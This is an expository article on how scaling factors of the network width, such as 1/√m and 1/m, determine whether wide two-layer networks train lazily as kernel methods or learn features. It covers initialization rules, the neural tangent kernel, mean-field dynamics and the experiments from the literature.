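# Scaling the first layer of a neural network by its width: 1/√m factors, lazy training and feature learning

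## Networks, width and the scaling factors at issue

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable weights, which a computer tunes until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. The formula arranges simple units called neurons in layers, and the width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Theorists have asked since the 1990s how a network behaves as its width grows without limit. The answer depends on scaling factors, which are powers of the width that multiply or divide the signals passing through the network. With some choices of these factors, a very wide network keeps adapting its hidden neurons to the data throughout training. With others, the hidden neurons hardly change, and training amounts to a kernel method, a simpler procedure that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Most of the theory concerns a factor on the network's output. A factor of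 one over the square root of the width can also be applied to the first layer, where its effect depends on the nonlinear function in the neurons, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate.

### A two-layer network

The smallest network in which the question arises has one hidden layer. Its input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and its output is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to m.

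The letter m stands for the width (many authors write n, N or h) and d for the input dimension. Neuron j has d weights, which make up the vector wⱼ. Its pre-activation is wⱼ·x, the weighted sum of the input's entries, and a fixed nonlinear function σ turns the pre-activation into the activation. The output adds up the m activations with weights aⱼ. The first layer consists of the vectors wⱼ, which contain md weights in all, and the output layer consists of the m numbers aⱼ. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation, but the formula above leaves it out.

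The two choices of σ that matter here are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight around zero. ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, so a positive factor inside the function can move outside unchanged. Tanh is not positively homogeneous. A small factor inside it moves the neuron into the nearly straight part of the curve, and a large one moves its output toward −1 or 1.

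Training starts from random weights, usually Gaussian with mean zero, and proceeds by gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on the examples. At each step the computer finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight the opposite way by the gradient times a number η, the learning rate. For the network above, the derivatives of the output are short:

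∂f/∂aⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x) and ∂f/∂wⱼ = aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) x.

The second expression contains aⱼ, so how fast the first layer moves depends on the size of the output weights. Much of the theory replaces the discrete steps with continuous motion, called gradient flow, as in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023). In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) keep the steps discrete, arguing that practitioners usually make them as large as they can.

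### Why square roots appear

The sum of m independent random numbers, each with mean zero and variance 1, has variance m because variances of independent numbers add. Its typical size is therefore √m, which is much smaller than m because positive and negative terms largely cancel. LibreTexts' *Weight initialization* gives the example of a neuron with unit-variance Gaussian weights and bias, and 1,000 inputs, half set to 1 and half to 0. Its pre-activation is a sum of 501 Gaussian numbers, with standard deviation √501, about 22.4. For an input of that size, tanh is close to its limit and its derivative is practically zero, so gradient descent can barely change the neuron's incoming weights.

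Dividing the sum by √m fixes this. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains that, by the central limit theorem, the result tends to a Gaussian of variance 1. Dividing by m instead sends the sum to zero, and without any scaling its variance grows without limit. The argument requires independent terms with mean zero. A sum of m squares has no cancellation and grows like m, so dividing it by m keeps it steady. Both powers therefore appear in the theory of wide networks, often in the same line.

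The square-root rule sets the scale of the starting weights in both layers. A pre-activation is a sum of d terms. If the entries of the input have size about 1, first-layer weights of variance 1/d give pre-activations of size about 1. The output is a sum of m terms, and output weights of variance 1/m keep its size independent of the width. In both layers the variance is 1/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to a neuron. The rule is named after Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *Efficient Backprop* (1998), a collection of practical tricks for training networks. Course notes at Willamette University derive a version of it for weights drawn uniformly between −r and r, with r equal to 1/√fan-in. These weights have variance r²/3, so the pre-activation has variance 1/3 instead of 1, a constant factor that does not affect the scaling.

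The constant changes again for ReLU. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) observed in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that ReLU cuts off half of a symmetric distribution, so the mean square of an activation is half the variance of the pre-activation. Weights of variance 2/fan-in compensate for this halving. The first layer needs only 1/fan-in because no ReLU acts on the input, but He and colleagues used 2/fan-in there too for simplicity, since an extra constant in a single layer does no harm. An extra factor β in every layer is harmful because it compounds to β^L after L layers. In their experiments, a 30-layer network trained with the factor of 2 and stalled completely without it, while a 22-layer network trained either way.

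The same paper gives a second version of the rule, which keeps gradients steady on the way back through the network instead of signals on the way forward. It sets the variance to 2/fan-out, where fan-out is the number of neurons that an input feeds. He and colleagues found either version sufficient and allowed the fan-out version in the first layer too, again because one layer's factor cannot compound. That reasoning holds for depth but not for width, because the fan-out of the first layer is m. Weights of variance 2/m shrink as the network widens, and the pre-activations shrink with them, like 1/√m. Yang and Hu point out the same effect in the TensorFlow library, whose default starting variance (the Glorot rule) is proportional to 1/(fan-in + fan-out), so first-layer pre-activations go to zero as the width grows. A programmer can therefore get a factor of 1/√m on the first layer from the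 default initialization, without writing it into the code.

### Where the factor sits

Instead of shrinking the starting weights, one can give them variance 1 and write the scaling into the formula as a multiplier, a fixed number in front of the trainable weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, did this with a factor of 1/√fan-in in every layer. For two layers it gives

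f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d).

This formula has two square roots, and a network can have a third inside σ. Their effects are easy to confuse.

| Operation | Formula | Effect as m grows, with d fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the pre-activations by √d | Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d) | None: the factor is a constant |
| Divide the activations by √m on their way to the output | (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d) | Each neuron adds less to the output |
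| Divide the pre-activations by √m, inside σ | Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√(md)) | Each neuron works on a smaller number |

Deep networks are one source of the confusion. When several hidden layers all have width m, the pre-activations of the second hidden layer are sums of m terms and are routinely scaled by 1/√m. Those of the first hidden layer are sums of only d terms. Pehlevan and Bordelon distinguish the two cases by writing 1/√D for the inputs and 1/√N for the hidden layers, but a phrase such as "divide each layer by the square root of its width" obscures the difference. Dividing by √d is enough in the first layer, and also dividing by √m makes the pre-activations vanish in the limit.

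With ReLU, a factor of 1/√m inside σ is equivalent to the same factor on the activations. With tanh, the two placements give different networks, and theorists began studying this difference in 2020. With either activation, the power of m that divides the output strongly affects training. According to *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020), dividing by √m leads to the nearly linear training of a kernel method, while dividing by m leads to the strongly nonlinear training known as mean-field dynamics.

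### Multiplier, starting size and learning rate

A factor of 1/√m can be placed in an output layer's multiplier or in its starting weights. Of two otherwise identical networks, one might have unit-variance output weights and a multiplier of 1/√m, while the other has the same weights divided by √m and no multiplier. Both compute the same function at the start, but they train differently under the same learning rate, because gradient descent updates the weights and the multiplier scales the effect of those updates on the function.

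Jacot and colleagues note that their formula can represent the same set of functions as a network with LeCun's starting weights, but its derivatives with respect to the weights are smaller by a factor of √fan-in. They compensate with a learning rate of 1.0, which they call larger than usual, and liken the result to a conventional network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, states that raising the multiplier while shrinking the starting weights to keep their product fixed leaves the forward signal unchanged but makes the gradient larger.

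Each layer has three settings: the multiplier, the initial size of the weights and the learning rate. A change in one can cancel changes in the other two. Karkada tabulates three ways of writing the same family of networks, one with every learning rate equal to 1, one with every initial variance equal to 1, and one with no multipliers. All three train identically if the remaining settings are chosen to match. Two papers with different-looking formulas may therefore study the same network. Papers also use the same formula for different networks, so a theorem about "the 1/√m scaling" is hard to interpret without knowing all three settings.

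A parameterisation is a rule for how the dials depend on width. Different rules can't be told apart at a single width. With 64 neurons, for example, 1/√m is 0.125, and any rule can reproduce that number with a suitable constant. The differences appear when the network is widened. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) demonstrates this with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by widening a network of width 64 according to two different rules. As the network widened, the error on unseen images grew under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, known as the NTK parameterisation, but fell under the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. Both series started from the same network and all other settings were fixed, so the opposite trends come from the rule alone.

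### What it means for features to move

The hidden layer's m activations are the network's features. They describe the input, and the output layer computes the prediction from them. Two kernels, which are functions that assign a number to a pair of inputs, show what training does to the features.

Consider a small gradient step on a single example with input x′. It changes the output at x′, and since all inputs share the same weights, it changes the output at any other input x as well. To first order in η, the change at x is −η K(x, x′) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x′, where

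K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

multiplies the gradients of the output at the two inputs, weight by weight, and adds up the products. K is the tangent kernel, in full the neural tangent kernel or NTK. For the network with a factor of 1/√m on its activations (and no √d, to keep the formula short) it works out as

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′).

The term before the plus sign comes from training the output weights, and the term after it comes from training the first layer. Both are averages over neurons, so at large width they start training close to fixed values that don't depend on the random draw. The first term is itself a kernel, called the feature kernel. It is the average product of the hidden activations at two inputs, and it is large when the hidden layer responds to both in the same way.

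In lazy training, the tangent kernel keeps its starting value. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines the term by comparing the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, a model whose output changes in proportion to any change in the weights. Early in training the two always follow nearly the same path, and training is lazy if they still do when the algorithm stops. Despite the name, training the first layer of a lazy network can still affect the output. Each hidden activation changes by an amount that shrinks with the width, but Jacot and colleagues note that there are so many activations that their collective change is significant. This change accounts for the second part of the kernel above.

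Feature learning means that training changes the hidden activations by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. This definition, like that of a fixed kernel, concerns the infinite-width limit. The activations in any finite network change somewhat, and Yang and Hu stress that a parameterisation with no feature learning in the limit can still show some at ordinary widths.

Chizat and colleagues showed this contrast by training a two-layer ReLU network on two-dimensional inputs, so that each hidden neuron could be plotted as a point in the plane. They generated the correct answers with a network of three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the hidden neurons moved across the plane and lined up with the three directions of the generating network, but when the starting weights were large, they stayed close to where they began. Both networks fitted the training data almost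 perfectly, so the difference could not be seen from the training error alone.

The feature kernel matters most when somebody wants to reuse a network. A common practice is to train a network on one task, then replace its output layer with a new one fitted to the old features for another task. Yang and Hu explain that what the new layer can learn depends only on the feature kernel, so if the earlier training left the kernel unchanged, it doesn't help with the new task. Training could in principle change the activations but not the kernel, for example by rotating all the activation vectors together, which preserves the inner products between them. Yang and Hu prove that in the broad class of networks they study, the kernel changes whenever the activations do. They illustrate feature learning with Word2Vec, a method that assigns each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in text.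 After training, the vectors for American cities and states in the infinitely wide lazy network were essentially as random as at the start. In the feature-learning networks, the cities separated from the states, and the separation was cleaner in wider networks.

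## 1994 to 2018: two ways to scale the output of a wide network

The lazy limit and the feature-learning limit of a two-layer network both date from 2018, but the 1/√m factor in the lazy limit comes from earlier work on untrained networks.

### Random networks as Gaussian processes

In 1994 Radford Neal, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, worked out what a two-layer network with random weights computes as its width goes to infinity. He was working in Bayesian statistics, which starts from a probability distribution over possible answers, called the prior, and updates it with data. A network's prior is a distribution over its weights, but few people have beliefs about individual weights, so what matters is the distribution over functions that the weights produce. Around 1990, practitioners often kept networks small to avoid fitting noise. Neal looked for priors under which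 the distribution over functions converges as the width grows, which would make that precaution unnecessary.

Neal applied the central limit theorem to the output's m random terms aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), which have finite variance. With output weights of standard deviation proportional to 1/√m, the output at a fixed input x becomes Gaussian as m grows. The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once, so the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. When its mean is zero, its covariance function, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, determines it completely. For output weights of variance 1/m, the covariance function is

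C(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where E averages over the random first-layer weights w. This is the feature kernel of an infinitely wide network before training. Neal proved that the limit exists, and Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated the covariance function explicitly for certain activation functions and weight distributions. With that formula one can make Bayesian predictions from an infinitely wide network without ever building one.

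The first layer needs no factor of the width here. In course slides for *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) compares random functions from networks with 1 and 100 hidden neurons. The standard deviation of the output weights falls from 4 to 4/√100, or 0.4, while that of the first-layer weights stays at 7. Larger first-layer weights make the functions more "wiggly". With tanh neurons, a width-dependent factor in the first layer would therefore change the shape of the functions as well as their size.

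Neal also saw the drawback that each output weight goes to zero as the network widens, which makes the hidden neurons "individually of no importance" (Neal, 2022, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*). The alternative was to draw the output weights from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy distribution, with a spread proportional to 1/m. A few neurons then keep large output weights at any width and can act as "hidden features" found from the data. This 1/m factor is unrelated to the mean-field one and is needed because a sum of m Cauchy variables grows like m instead of √m.

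### The tangent-kernel limit

Bayesian prediction from a Gaussian process involves no gradient descent, so Neal's result did not show what happens when a wide network is trained by gradient descent. Jacot and colleagues answered this in June 2018 for networks with unit-variance weights and a multiplier of 1/√fan-in in every layer. They proved that the tangent kernel at the start of training, which is random at finite width, converges as the hidden layers widen to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant during training over any finite period in which the accumulated error stays bounded, as it does for squared error. The proof takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time and requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They thought the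 smoothness condition unnecessary and used ReLU in their experiments.

A constant kernel makes training easy to solve. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and half the mean squared error, gradient flow changes the output at any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is linear in f, so the errors on the n examples split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Each component shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue divided by n, so components with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early, since the slower components tend to be noisier.

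If training runs to the end and the kernel matrix K is invertible, the final function is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀],

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the examples, y lists the correct answers, and f₀ is the starting function, which in the second bracketed term stands for the list of its values on the examples. The part before the brackets is ordinary kernel regression. The bracketed part is what remains of Neal's Gaussian process. It is zero on the training examples but random elsewhere, so two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights still disagree on new inputs.

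To see how quickly networks approach the limit as they widen, Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks of widths 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps, with ten random starts each. The kernel of the narrower networks grew visibly during training, while that of the wider ones hardly changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, narrow networks also converged faster than wide ones, probably because their kernels grew, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The approximation has remained a standard tool. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) ranks it among the most successful ways to analyse training and generalisation, and credits it with reviving research on kernel regression.

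### Neurons as particles

Four papers that appeared in April and May 2018 divided the output by m instead:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x).

The four papers, all from 2018, were *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* by Chizat and Bach; and *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

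With this scaling the output is an average over neurons. Neuron j is a point θⱼ = (aⱼ, wⱼ) in a space of d + 1 dimensions, and swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so only the distribution of the points matters. If ρ is that distribution, the output is f(x; ρ) = ∫ aσ(w·x) ρ(dθ). Training moves the points around. Mei and colleagues compare them to the particles of a gas, which physicists describe by a density instead of following each particle. For squared error they derived this equation for the density:

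∂ρₜ/∂t = 2ξ(t) ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

Its terms have the following meanings:

- ρₜ(θ) is the density of neurons at the point θ after training time t.
- ξ(t) is the learning-rate schedule, and the 2 comes from differentiating the squared error.
- V(θ) = −E[y aσ(w·x)], averaged over the data, is low for a neuron whose signal agrees with the correct answers y.
- U(θ, θ′) = E[aσ(w·x) a′σ(w′·x)] measures the overlap between the signals of two neurons. It is high when they contribute the same thing, and so acts as a repulsion between them.
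- Ψ adds the two effects into a landscape for a single neuron. Each neuron moves downhill on it with velocity −2ξ(t)∇Ψ.
- ∇· is the divergence, the net flow out of a point. Writing the right-hand side as a divergence expresses that neurons move continuously and that their number stays the same.

Substituting the definitions of V and U gives a shorter form, Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x; ρ) − y) aσ(w·x)], which is the average product of the network's current error and the neuron's signal. The other neurons affect this one only through the total output f. Physicists call this a mean-field theory because each particle responds to the average of all the others.

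The width does not appear in the equation. Mei and colleagues concluded that the number of training steps needed to get close to the optimum doesn't depend on m either, once m is much larger than the number of weights per neuron. They tested the equation by training a network of 800 neurons to tell apart two 40-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. The lengths of the trained weight vectors closely followed the predicted distribution. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained networks on MNIST and found that histograms of the output weights were nearly identical for widths of 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000.

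All of this depends on a large learning rate. The multiplier scales each neuron's gradient by 1/m, so with a learning rate that didn't grow with m, the weights of a wide network would barely move. The four papers compensate in different ways. Mei and colleagues leave the 1/m out of the update rule, Chizat and Bach multiply the gradient by m, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden multiply the loss by m. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos keep the small steps but take m times as many. In the limit, each is equivalent to a learning rate proportional to m.

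The particle picture was attractive in 2018 mainly because it might explain why gradient descent finds good solutions. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the loss is convex in the distribution ρ. Mei and colleagues warned that this convexity alone doesn't guarantee a good solution, because neurons can't jump between regions. For example, if they occupy two separate regions, the share in each stays fixed while the regions remain separate, even if a better solution requires a different split. Chizat and Bach proved that if the distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the starting neurons are spread widely enough and the network is homogeneous in suitable weights (in some cases, the output weight aⱼ is enough). Their theorem doesn't specify how wide the network must be or how long it must train. In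 their experiments, though, modest widths were enough, and moving the neurons worked far better than fixing a very large number of them and training only the output weights.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden reached a similar conclusion and added that the remaining error shrinks like 1/m, but they used formal calculations and left rigorous proofs for later. Extending the limit to deeper networks was harder because a neuron in a middle layer interacts with neurons on both sides. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended it to any fixed number of hidden layers, and work from 2020 onward gave a general classification of the scalings for deep networks.

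### One gradient step under each scaling

The two limits use the same network with the same unit-variance starting weights. They differ only in the divisor of the output, here s, and in the learning rate η. Suppose that the network takes one step on a single example (x, y) with loss ½(f − y)², and write e = y − f for the amount by which the output falls short. With no extra factor on the first layer, the weights change by

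Δaⱼ = (ηe/s) σ(wⱼ·x) and Δwⱼ = (ηe/s) aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x) x,

and, to first order, the output at x changes by

Δf = (ηe/s²) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x)² + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·x)²|x|²].

The sum has m nonnegative terms, so it grows like m. Each weight therefore moves by about η/s, and the output by about ηm/s². With s = √m and a fixed η, the weights move by about 1/√m while the output moves by an amount of order 1. With s = m and η proportional to m, the weights and the output both move by an amount of order 1.

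This example uses m = 10,000 ReLU neurons, an input of length 1 and a shortfall of e = 1, so the sum is about m. The single-neuron rows are for a neuron with aⱼ = 1 and wⱼ·x = 1.

| | Output divided by √m, η = 0.1 | Output divided by m, η = 0.1 × m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the output at the start | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| The neuron's contribution to the output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in its output weight | 0.001 | 0.1 |
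| Change in its activation | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Change in its contribution | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Change in the output | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The neuron's contribution changes by the same amount in both networks. Under the 1/√m scaling, it starts out a hundred times larger, so it only has to change by 0.2%. Under the 1/m scaling, it has to change by about 20%, which requires the neuron's weights to move visibly.

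The output can change even though each neuron barely changes, because the small changes all push the output the same way. Before training, the neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and on the training example used for the step, every neuron's contribution changes in the same direction or not at all. The average change across neurons is 0.00001, so 10,000 of them add up to 0.1. With random signs they would add up to about 0.001. At another input x′, the squares in the sum become products, some of which can be negative, but their average is generally not zero, so they don't cancel. Their sum gives the tangent kernel K(x, x′).

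Jacot and colleagues give a simpler model with the same behaviour, a sum of P fixed random functions with adjustable coefficients, divided by √P. Each coefficient moves by about 1/√P, which changes the output by about 1/P, so the P changes together are of order 1. The model can fit data even though it has no features that could adapt.

A larger learning rate does not make feature learning possible under the 1/√m scaling. In the left-hand column, moving each weight by 0.1 would take a learning rate of 10. The output would then move by about 10 instead of the required 1, and the overshoot would grow with width. Under the 1/m scaling, each neuron has so little influence on the output that the weights and the output can both move by a moderate amount.

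### Why the feature kernel freezes or moves

The feature kernel is an average over neurons, so it can't change by more than its terms typically do. Under the 1/√m scaling, each activation changes by about 1/√m, so the change in the kernel vanishes in the infinite-width limit. The rest of the tangent kernel is also an average over neurons, so its change vanishes too.

The kernel changes even less than this bound suggests. The change in an activation is proportional to aⱼ, which is positive for some neurons and negative for others, so most of the first-order change cancels. In the example above, the feature kernel at the training input starts near 0.5 and typically changes by about 0.00001 in one step, and this change falls like 1/m. The same cancellation occurs under the 1/m scaling, but the squares of the activation changes do not cancel, and they raise the kernel by about 0.005 on average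 at any large width. Later steps have a larger effect because, after the first step, neurons that respond strongly to the example tend to have larger output weights, so their activation changes no longer average out.

In the mean-field limit, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's equation for the output has the same form as the one for a lazy network, with a kernel that multiplies the errors. This kernel is the same average over neurons as the tangent kernel of the 1/√m network, but taken over the current distribution ρₜ instead of the starting one. As the neurons move, ρₜ and the kernel change, so the equation is no longer linear and its result has no closed formula like kernel regression. *Generalization and infinite width*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hidden layers in the lazy limit as "frozen" in their starting configuration. It also calls feature learning a silly name, because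 the term means only that the hidden layers learn, not necessarily that they learn features a person would recognise.

The mean-field output starts near zero because its m random terms add up to only about √m, and dividing by m leaves about 1/√m. The starting function therefore disappears as m grows, as long as the output weights have mean zero and are independent of the first layer. The randomness that persists in the lazy network disappears too. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved, for smooth and bounded activation functions, that the trained mean-field network converges to a deterministic one, even though its starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. With the same starting weights, the mean-field network is the 1/√m network divided by another √m, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach soon attributed lazy training to this difference in overall scale.

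## 2018 to 2020: lazy training explained by the scale of the model

In a note of December 2018, expanded in 2019, Chizat and colleagues argued that lazy training, in which the weights hardly move, is caused by the scale of the model's output. The first proofs that gradient descent can fit any data with a wide network had relied on lazy training, which made it look like a consequence of having many neurons. But almost any smooth model is lazy, however few weights it has, if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Width matters because the usual parameterisations raise this scale as the network widens.

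### Laziness with a single weight

A model with one weight w shows the effect. Let its output be f = α(w² − 1), start it at w = 1, where the output is 0, and train it to output 1. Training has to bring w² to 1 + 1/α. With α = 1, w ends at 1.41, and the derivative of the output, 2αw, grows by 41%. With α = 100, w ends at 1.005 and the derivative grows by only 0.5%, so the model stays very close to its linear approximation throughout training.

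A large α makes training lazy here only because the output starts at zero. Without the −1, the output is αw², which starts at 100 when α is 100. To bring it down to 1, w must fall from 1 to 0.1, which reduces the derivative by 90%. The larger multiplier makes the output more responsive to changes in w, but also increases the initial error.

### The criterion

The general argument compares two effects of one small gradient step. Let h(w) be the function that the model computes with weights w, Dh its derivative with respect to the weights, and D²h its second derivative. Training is lazy if the loss F falls a long way before Dh changes much. A step with learning rate η moves the weights by η‖∇F‖, where the bars denote size, so

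relative fall in the loss ≈ η‖∇F‖²/F, and

relative change in Dh ≤ η‖∇F‖ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖.

The learning rate cancels when one divides the second expression by the first. For half the squared distance to a target y\*, ‖∇F‖ is roughly ‖Dh‖ ‖h − y\*‖. Up to a factor of 2, the condition for laziness is then

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y\*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1,

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. In words, κ is the distance the output has to travel, times the curvature of the model, divided by the square of its slope. In the one-weight example κ is 1/(2α), which gives 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100, close to the actual changes of 41% and 0.5%. For the version that starts at 100, κ is again about 0.5.

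Multiplying any model by α multiplies both its slope and its curvature by α, so

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y\*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If h(w₀) is zero, κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Otherwise the distance term eventually grows in proportion to α, and κ levels off. Larger starting weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so the network becomes lazy as its starting weights grow, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

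A small κ guarantees laziness, but Chizat and colleagues note that training can also be lazy when κ is large.

### Why width usually brings laziness

For the two-layer network f(x) = α(m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), three estimates give the size of κ:

- The starting output, a sum of m random terms, has size about √m·α(m).
- The squared slope, a sum of m squares, is about m·α(m)².
- The curvature is about α(m) at any width. Each weight belongs to one neuron, so the second derivatives that link different neurons are zero, and the most strongly curved single neuron determines the size of D²h.

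With a target of size about 1, these combine to

κ ≲ (√m·α(m) + 1) · α(m) / (m·α(m)²) = 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

The table evaluates this bound for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

| Output multiplier α(m) | Size of the starting output | Bound on κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1/√m | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1/m^0.9 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1/m | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The bound goes to zero whenever m·α(m) grows without limit. Every multiplier that shrinks more slowly than 1/m therefore leads to lazy training at large width, and 1/m is the critical scaling. The derivation assumes a smooth activation function and independent neurons whose contributions have mean zero. It doesn't prove that features move at 1/m, because training can still be lazy when κ is large, but the mean-field limit shows that neurons move at this scaling.

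### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns gradient flow on the loss R(αh(w))/α², where R measures the error of the output. Dividing by α² is equivalent to using a learning rate proportional to 1/α², and it keeps the training time comparable for different values of α. A mean-field network is a 1/√m network with its output multiplied by a further α = 1/√m, so this rule gives its usual learning rate, proportional to m.

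Suppose h(w₀) = 0. Over any fixed training time, as α grows, the weights move from their starting values by at most order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the linearised model's weights. The outputs of the two models differ by order 1/α. These bounds don't require a convex loss, but their constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For squared error, a more useful bound is that the gap between the outputs after K steps, relative to the initial error, is at most about K²κ.

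Chizat and colleagues also studied training until convergence, for losses such as squared error that are strongly convex in the output. If the model has enough weights to produce any small change in its outputs on the data, a large α guarantees exponentially fast convergence to a global minimum. This result requires only a small starting output, but the comparison with the linearised model still requires a starting output of exactly zero. If the model has too few weights to produce every small change in its outputs, it converges to a local minimum near its starting weights, and a better solution may lie farther away.

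An ordinary random network does not output exactly zero at the start of training. Experimenters can make it do so either by subtracting the starting function from the output or by creating the neurons in identical pairs with opposite output weights, whose contributions cancel until training makes the two neurons differ.

### Lazy networks did worse in the first tests

The theorems make training predictable, but they don't show whether lazy networks perform well on new inputs. In one test, Chizat and colleagues generated 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions with a "teacher" network of three ReLU neurons and trained "student" networks of 50 neurons on them. The error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. To check that the networks with large starting weights had not just trained for too long, they also plotted the lowest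 error each network reached during training.

In a second test, students with a multiplier of 1/√m generalised poorly as they widened, while with 1/m their error stayed close to zero. In a third test, students with 50 neurons trained on a stream of fresh examples, so they could not overfit. Those with large starting weights still got stuck at a high error, which is consistent with the theorem on local minima. The design of all three tests favours feature learning, because the correct answer depends on only three directions out of 100.

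The team also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They took VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, subtracted its starting output and raised α in steps from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped and then levelled off. They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, another standard network, sevenfold, in case extra width helped the lazy versions.

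| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, α = 10⁷ | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, α = 10⁷ | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse even than a linear method on random, untrained features, which reached 84.2%. They also failed to fit their own training data, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues traced this failure to very small eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, which leave parts of the error almost unchanged in any realistic training time. Another group had reached 77.4% with a linearised convolutional network designed to avoid this problem, so part of the lazy networks' shortfall came from slow training rather than from the lack of learned features. Chizat and colleagues accepted that networks with standard starting weights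 become lazy as all their layers widen, but argued that the networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

### The crossover at finite width

A practical network has a particular width and scale, so it is useful to know where it lies between the two limits. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* by scaling the last layer as α/√m and subtracting the network's initial output. A constant α gives the NTK parameterisation, and α proportional to 1/√m gives the mean-field one. Most of their networks had three fully connected hidden layers and sorted 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing into two groups. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and trained each network until it classified every training image correctly by a set margin.

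A race between two processes determines the regime. With the loss divided by α², each hidden activation moves at a rate of about 1/(√m·α), so it changes by an amount of order 1 after a time

t₁ ~ √m·α.

A lazy network fits the data in a time of order 1, whatever its width. Training therefore finishes before the features have moved if √m·α is much larger than 1, but the features move first if it is much smaller. The crossover lies at α\* ~ 1/√m, where the total multiplier α\*/√m equals the critical 1/m. Geiger and colleagues describe this argument as heuristic, but their measurements support it. Their curves of test error against √m·α coincided for different widths after the error was shifted and rescaled for each width. The curves for the change in the tangent kernel coincided without rescaling. Later work turned this combination of width and scale into a single adjustable number for the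 strength of feature learning.

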